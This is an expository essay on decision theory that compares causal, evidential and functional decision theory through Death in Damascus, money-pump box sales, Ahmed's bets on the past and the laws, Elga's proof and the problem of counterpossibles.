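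James Joyce similarly explains why two-boxers end up poorer. According to Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, Joyce thinks that comparing the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers is misleading because the two groups had different options. Two-boxers nearly always faced an empty opaque box and took all the money available, while one-boxers faced a full one and left money behind. Gibbard and Harper add that if a predictor rewards people for being predictably irrational, irrational people will get rich. Their point is harder to apply to twins, because nobody rewards twins for irrationality, and a cooperator does well only because its copy has reasoned the same way.

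Joyce's defence also assumes that a defector whose twin defects could have cooperated and received 0. This doesn't refute CDT, since FDT needs an impossible supposition too, but it means causal theorists can't settle the matter just by pointing to the options each twin "actually" had.

### Death in Damascus

In the twin problem, CDT's advice does not change when the agent's beliefs do, but in a problem that Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978, it changes every time the agent starts to follow it. Armendt (2019) retells their story in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there. Death works from an appointment book based on predictions made weeks earlier, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city where he will be.

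Levinstein and Soares use a version with a perfect predictor. The agent values its life at $1,000 and can stay in Damascus for free or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent flees to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Let q be the probability that Death goes to Damascus. CDT gives these values:

- stay: 1,000 × (1 − q)
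- flee: 999 × q − 1 × (1 − q) = 1,000q − 1

If an agent is sure it will stay, it is also sure that Death will be in Damascus, so q is 1 and fleeing looks better by $999. If it is sure it will flee, q is 0 and staying looks better by $1,001. The CDT agent therefore behaves like the contrary agent in front of transparent boxes, except that it reacts to its own expected choice and never sees the forecast.

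EDT and FDT both recommend staying. The agent will die in either city, and staying saves $1.

### Is the problem or the theory at fault?

The anonymous game theorist in MIRI's published exchange thought that the problem itself was defective, because three claims about the agent cannot all be true:

- Death is certain to find the agent.
- The agent has correct beliefs about its own act.
- The agent chooses the best response to its beliefs.

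If the agent stays and its beliefs are correct, it expects to stay and can infer that Death will be in Damascus. CDT then recommends fleeing, so an agent that follows CDT would not stay. The same reasoning rules out fleeing. Game theorists normally assume that players have correct expectations and respond to them optimally, so the correspondent thought it unfair to ask what a rational agent would do in a story where it cannot do both. Perhaps CDT should just report an error.

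Soares replied that the conflict comes from CDT's idea of a "best response". To find the best response, an agent must work out what would follow from each act, and the dispute is about how to do that. If Death's location varies with the output of the agent's decision procedure, as FDT assumes, staying is the best response to the belief that one will stay, and all three claims are true. Soares agreed that a machine following CDT's formula exactly would crash or loop forever, but he considered this a fault in the formula.

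The story alone is consistent and determinate. An agent that always stays dies in Damascus, and an agent that always flees dies in Aleppo. A contradiction appears only if the agent is also a causal decision theorist with perfect knowledge of what it will do. Soares is therefore right that the problem can arise, but CDT's defenders need not accept that their theory fails. They can reject the assumption of perfect knowledge by arguing that an agent should not be certain of its choice while it is still deliberating.

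### Deliberating until the options tie

The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a model of deliberation that CDT's defenders use for this purpose. At each step, the agent calculates the value of its options and becomes more confident that it will choose whichever looks better. It then updates its beliefs about the predictor and calculates again.

Levinstein and Soares start with an agent that is 90% confident it will stay. Under CDT, staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so the agent becomes more confident that it will flee. That makes it more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes fleeing less attractive. The agent reaches equilibrium when the two options have the same value, which happens when its confidence that it will stay is q = 0.5005. Armendt notes that an agent that revises its beliefs in large steps may swing back and forth, but will settle down if the steps shrink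 suitably.

In Newcomb's problem, the same process makes the agent increasingly confident that it will take both boxes and find the opaque one empty. In the twin problem, it makes the agent certain that both twins will defect. Deliberating to equilibrium therefore doesn't change CDT's verdict in either problem.

Causal theorists disagree about what the agent should do at the tie. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. According to Armendt, Arntzenius requires a rational agent to be in equilibrium from the start, and uses the step-by-step process to show that an equilibrium exists. The agent's "mixed decision" consists in having the equilibrium probabilities for its own acts. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many cases this proposal relies on a mistaken calculation of expected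 utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

Joyce holds that an agent should use all the free information it has before acting. Its evaluations of its options are free information about what it will do, so it should keep deliberating until those evaluations stop changing. It may then pick either city. Armendt thinks CDT needs neither Joyce's requirement nor Arntzenius's. Deliberation takes time, and an agent that must stop early should choose whatever looks best at that point. In practice, someone who recognizes this kind of problem can "just pick".

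Under all three accounts, an agent can therefore pay $1 to flee from Death while knowing that Death will find it. At equilibrium, CDT values each city at $499.50, even though no agent survives in either.

Arif Ahmed made this more uncomfortable by adding a coin. Travel is now free, but for $1 the agent can buy a coin to decide where to go, and Death cannot predict how it will land. Buying the coin gives the agent a 50% chance of survival, and without it death is certain. Under CDT, the agent should still not buy the coin, because the values of the two cities add up to $1,000, so at least one is worth $500 or more, while the coin is worth only $499.

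In a blog post called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz replies that Ahmed's argument neglects deliberation. A CDT agent can't settle on either city, so it apparently ends up exactly undecided between them and certain not to toss the coin. If Death can't foresee which city the agent's indecision will lead to, indecision works as well as the coin, and paying $1 for the toss would be a waste. If Death can foresee it, the agent turns down an even chance of survival to save $1.

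Schwarz points out in *Decision problems without equilibria* that the second possibility also threatens the equilibrium. Suppose death has a value of −10 and survival 0. An undecided agent knows that it will die, so its indecision is worth −10. But it doesn't know where Death is, so it values going straight to either city at −5. Both cities look better than remaining undecided, but as soon as the agent chooses one, the other looks better. Schwarz is unsure what CDT should recommend.

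A commenter replied that a fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium, which here gives each city a probability of one half. But if indecision also counts as an option, worth −10 wherever Death is, the theory both requires and forbids it. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not an extra option, but maintained that a theory that recommends it has to take its disutility into account.

Lu defends CDT by questioning the coin story. A predictor who foresees every choice but not a coin toss needs some explanation, and Lu argues that the intuition in favour of buying the coin becomes less clear once someone supplies one. It is reasonable to ask for an explanation, but one is easy to give if the agent is a deterministic program. Death could run the program to learn which city it will choose, but he couldn't predict an indeterministic coin that way.

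Finding an equilibrium can't make CDT recommend an act that is worse than another wherever the predictor is. Levinstein and Soares add a third destination, Mount Olympus, to Death in Damascus. Dying in either city is worth nothing, and surviving in either is worth $1,000. Dying on Olympus is worth $500 after the cost of the climb, because the agent gets to talk with the gods, while surviving there is worth −$1. Each city is therefore better than Olympus wherever Death goes, so CDT never recommends the climb. A CDT agent dies in a city and gets nothing, while an agent that climbs dies with an outcome worth $500. Someone who already accepts two-boxing can accept this result for similar reasons, so the example gives a committed causal theorist little new reason to abandon CDT.

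### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

Causal theorists often say that two-boxers are poorer because the predictor gave them worse options, but that reply is less convincing if the agent could have walked away without losing anything. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. A day earlier, the seller predicted the buyer's choice with 75% accuracy and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. The buyer has no way to randomize that the seller can't predict.

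Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of containing money. Buying therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so EDT recommends keeping the dollar.

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be a CDT buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box, respectively. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be one half or more. CDT therefore values buying at least one of the boxes at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more. The CDT agent buys a box, and after choosing it believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

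The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. Under CDT, the buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes after paying for it, but loses 5.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind itself to refuse on Tuesday, and it knows it will follow CDT then. On Monday it treats Tuesday's purchase like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept its money by declining both offers.

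Causal theorists can explain why their advice changes over time in Newcomb's problem. Committing to one box helps cause the million to be there only before the predictor examines the agent. No such change occurs between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction. The buyer's evaluation changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

Others had made similar arguments. *Death in Damascus*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent that is offered a $1 ticket that pays $11 if it survives. A CDT agent that doesn't update its beliefs while choosing buys the ticket, then realizes that it is worthless and sells it back for a cent. Abram Demski proposed a general scheme for exploiting CDT in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, but a commenter argued that it works only in problems like Death in Damascus, not in every problem where CDT and EDT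 disagree. The box sale has the same limitation. It exploits an agent whose best option changes with its expectations, so it doesn't work on a CDT agent playing against its twin, whose best option stays the same.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several ways to defend or repair CDT:

- **Being unpredictable.** A buyer with a truly random coin could make money in the original sale. But a seller who knows a deterministic program's source code can predict it perfectly, and one who can see the buyer toss a coin could empty both boxes in response.
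- **Choosing only acts that still look best once chosen.** Without randomizing, no such act exists. If the buyer expects to take one box, the other looks better, and if it expects to take neither, both boxes probably contain money.
- **Choosing a whole policy on Monday.** Declining both offers beats paying to cancel, so the buyer avoids the certain loss. But this version of CDT still buys a box when the sale is the only decision.
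- **Using several probability distributions.** A cautious buyer could judge each box by the distribution under which it is probably empty, and refuse both. The same buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The last repair matters most for Newcomb's problem because it lets someone avoid the loss while still two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT but allow for this kind of modification. It requires the buyer to abandon the idea that a rational agent always has one definite set of probabilities.

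Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, combines risk aversion with deliberation to equilibrium. The paper uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets agents give less weight to the chance of a better outcome. Suppose a buyer squares that chance. If a $1 box is as likely to hold $3 as nothing, buying it is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so the buyer refuses. But a buyer that is sure it will refuse should think each box at least 75% likely to be full. At 75%, buying is worth about $0.69 even after squaring, so it looks attractive again. In this example, risk aversion alone doesn't make refusing a stable choice.

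### A causal argument for one box

Wolfgang Spohn, who had defended two-boxing since 1976, argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box. The usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem has no arrow between the act and the prediction. Since the two are strongly correlated and neither causes the other, something else must cause both.

Eells suggested that an unknown common cause influences both the prediction and the beliefs and desires that lead the agent to act. He argued from self-knowledge that the agent should then take both boxes. Spohn suggests instead that the common cause is the decision itself, meaning the state of belief, desire and intention that produces the act. If this state also produces the prediction, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to put in the million.

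A simpler graph can leave out the decision and show only the act, the prediction and the payoff. Spohn then draws an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow means that the agent's decision causes both, not that the act affects the past.

The idea works best in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day, and will check their intention with a brain scan. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours. By noon the scan is over, so drinking seems pointless, and a person who foresees this may be unable to form the intention. Spohn replies that a firm decision made before midnight causes both the successful scan and the drinking. Since $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness, the person should make that decision and not reconsider it.

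Spohn denies that this is EDT under another name, because on his view correlations count only when the agent's own decision produces them. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless, he agrees with other causal theorists that a person who wants to smoke should do so. If the desire itself caused cancer, a rational person would do better to have neither the desire nor the habit.

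In Newcomb's problem, this condition holds only if the agent was committed to one box all along, the assumption Spohn himself found strange. It is even harder to meet for twins in separate rooms, where neither twin's decision causes the other's act. They act alike because of the earlier copying, which neither can now influence, so their situation is closer to Eells's graph than to Spohn's. In his work on game theory, Spohn offers a separate justification for cooperating, based on a new kind of equilibrium.

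Roland Poellinger replied to Spohn in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* and also concluded that the agent should take one box. His method adds non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal graph, so the decision doesn't have to come before the prediction. A non-causal link could also connect twins, but a theory that relies on it no longer ranks acts by their effects alone.

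## Can causal decision theory cope when the past and the laws fix the choice?

If the past and the laws of nature together determine what an agent does, its act is correlated with facts about the distant past that it can't influence, even when there is no predictor or copy. CDT holds fixed everything the agent doesn't cause, including the past and the laws. But as Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), the past and the laws logically settle the act, so the agent can't hold both fixed and still vary its choice.

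### A different past or a small miracle

Suppose an agent in a deterministic world keeps its hand down. If it had raised its hand, either the past or the laws would have been different. Theories of counterfactuals differ on which.

David Lewis answered that if the hand had gone up, the laws would have been slightly different. In the closest world where it goes up, history matches ours until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as one extra neuron firing, and afterwards everything follows our laws again. Lewis calls the event a miracle because it breaks our laws, though the laws of that world allow it.

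McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* explains the appeal of Lewis's account with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Fred teeters on the edge of a roof and then steps back to safety. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Both remarks make sense, but only the first, which holds the past fixed, is about the effects of jumping. CDT is a theory about effects, so its defenders usually adopt Lewis's account.

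Cian Dorr proposed a rival account in 2016, in which the closest world obeys our laws throughout and has a large-scale history like ours, but its microscopic details differ all the way back. If the agent had raised its hand, some particles would have been arranged differently millions of years ago.

The two accounts imply the same choices in everyday decisions, because the payoffs don't depend on what particles did in the distant past or on whether a law of nature has an exception. Arif Ahmed devised two bets in which they do.

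### Betting on the past

The first betting problem comes from Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory Is False* (2010). An agent certain of determinism must either raise its hand, which accepts Bet 1, or lower it, which accepts Bet 2. Both bets concern the proposition P that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that the agent now lowers its hand.

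| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise) | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower) | $1 | −$10 |

An agent that lowers its hand makes P true, in the sense that P is true in every lawful history where it does so, and wins $1. An agent that raises its hand always loses $1. The description is therefore consistent and gives each act exactly one outcome.

CDT nevertheless recommends Bet 1. P depends only on how things stood in 10 million BC, and a small miracle today wouldn't change that. If p is the agent's probability for P, it uses the same p for both acts:

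- Bet 1: p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead whatever p is, but two of the four terms cover combinations of act and past that are impossible under the actual laws. In the first sum, p × $10 is for the case where the past and the laws determine that the agent lowers its hand, but the agent raises it. In the second, (1 − p) × $10 is for the case where they determine that the agent raises its hand, but the agent lowers it.

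Lewis's account makes both combinations possible by adding a miracle. Ahmed relabels the columns according to whether a miracle occurs. In every world used in the CDT calculation, raising the hand wins $10 if something breaks a law of nature in the next few minutes and loses $1 otherwise. This shows that, under CDT, the agent should bet on a miracle despite being certain that none will happen.

As in the twin problem, deliberating longer doesn't help. An agent that becomes certain it will take Bet 1 expects, correctly, to lose $1, but it thinks Bet 2 would have lost $10.

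The payoffs have the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, so a committed two-boxer could accept Bet 1 too. But Ahmed reports that everyone he asked preferred Bet 2, including the causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. The bet requires only an agent who believes that determinism is true and compatible with free choice, a view Ahmed says some of his best friends hold, rather than a far-fetched predictor.

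Giving up strict determinism doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose the laws make the agent's act match an ancient state of the world only 80% of the time. Ahmed changes the payoffs to $3 and −$1 for the first bet and $1 and −$3 for the second. CDT still recommends the first bet, even though it loses 20 cents on average and the second gains 20 cents.

A causal theorist could say that raising one's hand does influence the distant past. Some philosophers define causes as whatever an agent can use to control something else, and on that definition CDT would recommend Bet 2. Ahmed replies that every human act would then cause all the ancient events that determined it, and he doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation.

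### Betting on the laws

Ahmed gives a second case in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013). Let L be a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, such as a version of Newtonian mechanics, and suppose the agent is 99% confident that L is true. The agent can endorse L, which pays $1 if L is true, or deny L, which pays $1 if L is false. Endorsing L seems obviously right.

CDT with Lewis's miracles gives a different answer. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) sets out the argument. Suppose L is true. If the agent endorses L, denying it would have required a miracle, which would have made L false and the denial correct. If the agent denies L, endorsing it would also have required a miracle, which would have made L false and the endorsement incorrect.

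| What is actually the case | Endorsing would pay | Denying would pay |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and the agent endorses it | $1 | $1 |
| L is true and the agent denies it | $0 | $0 |
| L is false | $0 | $1 |

The last row assumes that if L is false, it would still have been false if the agent had chosen differently. Denying L never pays less than endorsing it. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to endorse or deny L, whether or not L is true, then under CDT endorsing is worth 49.5 cents and denying is worth 50.5 cents.

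The sensible calculation gives endorsing L a value of 0.99 × $1, but half of that 0.99 comes from cases where L and the past determine that the agent *denies* L. In those cases, the agent cannot endorse L unless either L or the past is different. Lewis keeps the past and gives up L, so endorsing L would not win the dollar.

Dorr's account keeps L and changes the past, so it gives the right answer here. It is also right about Ahmed's first bet, because if the agent had raised its hand, the past would have determined that it did so. But in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment constructs a mirror image of that bet, in which the agent bets on whether the state the universe was *actually* in yesterday, together with whatever the laws are, determines that it lowers its hand. If the laws stay the same whatever the agent does, so does this proposition's truth value. With the same payoffs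 as before, CDT again recommends the bet that is certain to lose $1. McNamara says that Dmitri Gallow and Brian Hedden have also discussed problems for CDT combined with Dorr's account.

### Elga's proof

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) proves that no other account of counterfactuals can do better, as long as the agent values each act by supposing that it performs the act, adjusting its probabilities to fit, and calculating expected utility. EDT and most versions of CDT value acts this way.

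Elga gives the agent the same two acts and the same beliefs in two problems. In the first, the agent endorses L by raising its hand and denies L by keeping it down. The second is a Newcomb problem, in which the agent receives a large prize M if H is true and a small prize T if it keeps its hand down. H is the proposition about the past that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that the agent raises its hand. The truth of H corresponds to the million being in the box, and keeping the hand down corresponds to taking both boxes.

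These are the agent's probabilities after it supposes each act:

| | H and L | H, not L | L, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose it raises its hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose it keeps its hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

The two zeros are the impossible combinations. If H and L are both true, the hand must go up, and if L is true and H is false, it must stay down.

For a bet on the laws to be sensible, endorsing L must be worth more than denying it, so a > d + f. In the Newcomb problem, raising the hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. A causal theorist wants keeping it down to be worth more however large M is compared with T, which requires a + b ≤ d. But then a ≤ d, which contradicts a > d + f.

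Elga also shows that an agent who thinks L more likely than not cannot follow the obvious instruction to hold the past and the laws fixed by leaving the probabilities of both H and L unchanged. If L keeps its probability under both suppositions, a and e both equal that probability. If H also keeps its probability, d = a + b, so d is at least as large as a. The second row has to add up to 1, and d and e are each at least a, so the probability of L can be at most one half.

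A causal decision theorist therefore has to give up betting on the laws, two-boxing in this Newcomb problem, or using the same method of supposing for both. Evidential decision theorists give up two-boxing. Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds all three attractive and does not choose which to give up.

### Letting the prizes change the agent's beliefs

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) looks for a gap in the proof. Elga assumes that the agent has the same beliefs in both problems, but learning about the prizes can change what an agent expects to do, and therefore what it believes about the predictor's prediction or about the past.

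Fusco illustrates this with a person who is 75% sure of staying in Hoboken, New Jersey, instead of taking a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted Hoboken, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted Secaucus. CDT values staying at about $7.50 and going at about $3.75, so the person becomes more confident of staying and eventually stays. In a second problem, the person starts with the same beliefs, but the predictor has paid $20 into the person's bank account if she predicted Hoboken, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she predicted. This is a Newcomb problem, so CDT recommends the bus, and the person becomes confident of going to Secaucus and eventually goes.

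Similarly, an agent in Elga's problems could become confident that it will raise its hand in the first and keep it down in the second. Elga's proof rules out making both choices only for an agent that has the same probabilities in both problems when it acts. An agent that faces both problems at once has to add up the payoffs. Unless the small prize is worth more than the bet on the laws, the combined problem is no longer a Newcomb problem, so CDT doesn't require the agent to keep its hand down.

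Fusco is right about the gap, but changing beliefs can't close it unless the method of supposing also changes. Lewis's account always holds the past fixed, so d equals a + b whatever the agent believes. Endorsing L is worth a and denying it is worth d + f, so denying L is never worse, even if the agent has become certain it will endorse L. If the agent instead always holds L fixed and thinks L more likely than not, a is more than one half and d is less than one half. The agent then raises its hand in the Newcomb problem whenever M is large enough. Fusco says little about how supposing works and denies having to decide whether the past or the laws would have been different. But if the agent always holds the past fixed, or always holds L fixed, one of the two verdicts fails at every stage of deliberation.

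### Ignoring what the laws rule out

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep Lewis's counterfactuals but tell the agent to ignore some. It may be true that the agent would win $10 if it took Bet 1, but this is no reason to take the bet if winning would require breaking a law of nature. In their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, the agent first discards every combination of act and state that it knows the laws rule out. Then, for each act, it rescales the probabilities of the remaining states so they add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as CDT does.

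In Ahmed's first bet, discarding the combinations that the agent knows the laws rule out leaves one outcome for each act: −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, the agent knows of no such combinations, so it discards nothing and takes both boxes.

Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure the agent must be before it discards a combination. They consider three standards: certainty, high probability and knowledge. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that P determines Bet 2 and that the falsity of P determines Bet 1. If discarding requires certainty, it keeps all four outcomes and takes Bet 1. If a high probability is enough, it takes Bet 2.

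Their theory does not solve the bet on the laws. They later proposed a separate repair, which changes the counterfactuals so that L would still have been true if the agent had chosen differently. It does this either by admitting impossible worlds or by making the bet explicitly about the laws of the actual world.

Kment objects that two problems with the same source should not need two solutions, and offers a case that defeats both repairs together. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of landing tails. Raising the hand wins $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. If the agent raises its hand, P is certainly false, so it wins only with heads, 40% of the time. If it lowers its hand, P is certainly true, so it wins with tails, 60% of the time. The laws allow each act to win or lose, so the agent can't discard either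 outcome. If p is the probability it gives to P, it values raising its hand at 0.4 + 0.6p and lowering it at 0.6p, so it raises its hand, which is the worse bet.

### Evidential reasoning under determinism

Kment's own theory starts from the facts, including the past and the laws, that the agent's decision does not affect. When evaluating an act, the agent should assume that the act is compatible with all these facts, and then ask what would follow from it. To evaluate Bet 1 in Ahmed's first case, the agent assumes that the past and the laws allow it to take Bet 1. P must then be false, so Bet 1 loses $1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 wins $1.

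The result is a mixture of EDT and CDT. Assuming that the unaffected facts determine its act, the agent should reason as EDT recommends, because the act is possible only if those facts determine it. Assuming that they leave the act open, it should follow CDT. The agent then averages the two values, weighting each by the probability of its assumption given that the act is possible.

The answer in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on what the agent believes about determinism. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent considers both acts equally likely.

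| The agent is certain that the unaffected facts | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| determine its act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| leave its act open | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The values change abruptly when the agent moves from thinking that the past gives its act a 99.99% chance to thinking that the past determines it. Kment replies that the agent's relevant beliefs change abruptly too. If the past only makes one-boxing unlikely, the agent learns nothing by assuming that one-boxing is possible. But if the past determines the act, the agent can infer from the same assumption that it will take one box, so the million is probably there.

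With the figures above, taking one box is better whenever the agent gives determinism a probability of more than about 0.2%. This may be the more worrying result for causal theorists, because anyone who takes determinism at all seriously would have to give up two-boxing, even with a predictor who sometimes errs.

Kment's theory can also recommend denying a law that the agent believes. Suppose there are three possibilities:

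- L is true and the past determines that the agent denies it (60%).
- L is true and the past determines that the agent endorses it (10%).
- L is false and nothing determines the act (30%).

L is 70% likely. But the agent can endorse L only in the last two cases, where L has a one-quarter probability of being true, and can deny L only in the first and third, where L has a one-third probability of being false. The agent should therefore deny L. Kment finds this conclusion plausible on reflection, but it weakens the claim that the obvious answer about betting on the laws has been rescued.

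### Denying that there is a decision

James Joyce defends CDT by questioning whether these bets are real decisions. He argues that if L is true, only one of the acts is possible, so the agent isn't choosing between them. The agent should therefore compare the acts only on the assumption that L is false. This claim is narrower than the general argument that determinism abolishes choice. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can ignore determinism, because the value of staying dry, unlike the payoffs of Ahmed's bets, doesn't depend on what the past determined.

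Kment thinks that considering only the cases where determinism is false leads to absurd advice. Suppose an agent is nearly certain that determinism is true. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. An agent that considers only the cases where determinism is false will bet against it to gain a dollar.

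Sandgren and Williamson add a case in which each state rules out one act but leaves a choice between the other two:

| | State 1 (rules out A) | State 2 (rules out B) | State 3 (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Act B | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Act C | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Act A pays $100 only in the state where the agent can't perform it, so choosing A is pointless however likely that state is. B and C each pay $10 whenever they are possible. The agent has a decision to make and a reason to avoid A, but it can recognize this only by discarding individual outcomes, such as A's $100. Joyce's reply doesn't allow that, because it treats each state as a whole as either a real decision or not.

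### Changing what the agent holds fixed

Elga mentions another possibility, which McNamara develops, that an agent could hold the laws fixed when it bets on the laws and the past fixed when it faces a Newcomb problem about the past. People likewise hold different things fixed in different conversations, as the two remarks about Fred show. McNamara argues that CDT's basic idea survives if the theory allows for this sensitivity to context. Toby Solomon had considered and rejected a similar proposal in 2019.

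This gives the desired answer to each of Elga's problems separately, but the theory also needs a rule for cases where the agent faces both at once. If the agent holds the past fixed, both the bet on the laws and the Newcomb prize favour keeping its hand down. If it holds the laws fixed and M is large, both favour raising it. The answer depends entirely on the context, and Elga doubts that there is an obvious way to choose which context to use.

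### From laws of nature to computations

Lewis describes a consistent world with an exception to our laws, and Dorr describes a consistent world with a different past. The dispute is over which world should guide the choice. Under logical determinism, the agent's computation has the same output in both kinds of world as in ours.

A variant of Ahmed's first bet shows this. Let the agent be a program A with input x, and let P be the proposition that A(x) is "Bet 2". As before, Bet 1 always loses $1 and Bet 2 always wins $1, provided the hardware works. Suppose A(x) is "Bet 2", and consider what would have happened if the agent had taken Bet 1. A small miracle, such as a stray electrical charge in the processor, could make the machine take Bet 1, but A(x) would still be "Bet 2", so the machine would win $10. A different past could have put another program in the machine, but this would not change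 A(x) either, so Bet 1 would again win $10. Dorr's account gave the right answer to the original bet, but it fails here because P is now a mathematical statement, not a claim about the past.

Kment's theory and Sandgren and Williamson's do better if we count mathematics among the facts that the agent can't affect. The agent then rules out taking Bet 1 while A(x) is "Bet 2", and chooses Bet 2. But to do this it must treat both outputs as possible, even though one contradicts the mathematics. Under physical determinism, an agent that is unsure about the past has several consistent descriptions of the world to choose between, whereas a program that is unsure about its own output has only one.

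## What would be different if an algorithm returned an output it cannot return?

FDT requires a program to consider what would follow from each output it might return, including those arithmetic rules out. This is easy to calculate in simple cases, but it is much less clear what makes the result correct.

### Setting the value of a function

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, FDT takes three inputs. P is a probability distribution over the variables in the agent's model of the world, G is a graph of which variables depend on which, and x is the agent's observation. The formula is

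FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

The function appears on both sides because the agent's model includes a variable, again written A(x), for the output of the calculation the agent is performing. This self-reference is harmless because the agent needs a name for the variable but doesn't need to know its value, and a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

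In the graph for Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from A(x) to the agent's act and another from A(x) to the forecast. A separate variable makes the forecast accurate with probability 99%. The forecast determines what is in the opaque box, and the box and the act together determine the payoff. The agent goes through its possible outputs in turn:

1. It sets A(x) to "one box" and follows the arrows. The act becomes one-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff is $990,000.
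2. It sets A(x) to "both boxes" and follows the arrows again. The act becomes two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected payoff is $11,000.
3. It returns the output with the higher value, which is "one box".

Soares and Fallenstein represent the identical twins' shared algorithm as a single node with an arrow to each player's act, so no setting of that node gives one player 3 and the other 0.

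No arrow points into A(x) in these graphs, so setting A(x) cuts no links and has the same effect as learning its value, unless the agent is already certain that it will take one box. In that case, conditioning on "both boxes" would mean dividing by zero, but the graph still gives $11,000 because whoever drew it specified a forecast for each value of A(x). The answer to the counterpossible question is therefore built into the graph rather than derived from it.

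Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and adjusts the agent's probabilities to fit a scenario where the sentence is true, but they don't know how to define one. Instead, they require someone to supply a graph of the dependencies, just as CDT requires a causal graph. The comparison is only partly fair. Researchers can test a causal graph by changing one variable and watching the others, but nobody can change the value of 6288 + 1048 to see what else changes. Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

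### If every counterpossible is true

If A(x) is "one box", FDT's supposition that it is "both boxes" contradicts arithmetic. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion).

The standard theories of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in 1968 and 1973, have a similar consequence. On Lewis's account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is vacuously true whatever B is. The view that all counterpossibles are true is called vacuism.

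Vacuism's leading defender is the philosopher Timothy Williamson (not Sandgren's co-author). In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, he argues that vacuism does not depend on the details of Lewis's definition. Suppose the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make its "if" part true and which of those also make its "then" part true. For an impossible supposition, both sets of worlds are empty, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. "If A were true, A would be true" is surely correct, so the others must be true too.

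The best-known challenge to vacuism comes from Daniel Nolan, who in 1997 considered what would have happened if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle. Squaring the circle means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge, which is impossible. It seems true that sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have cared, but vacuism makes both claims true.

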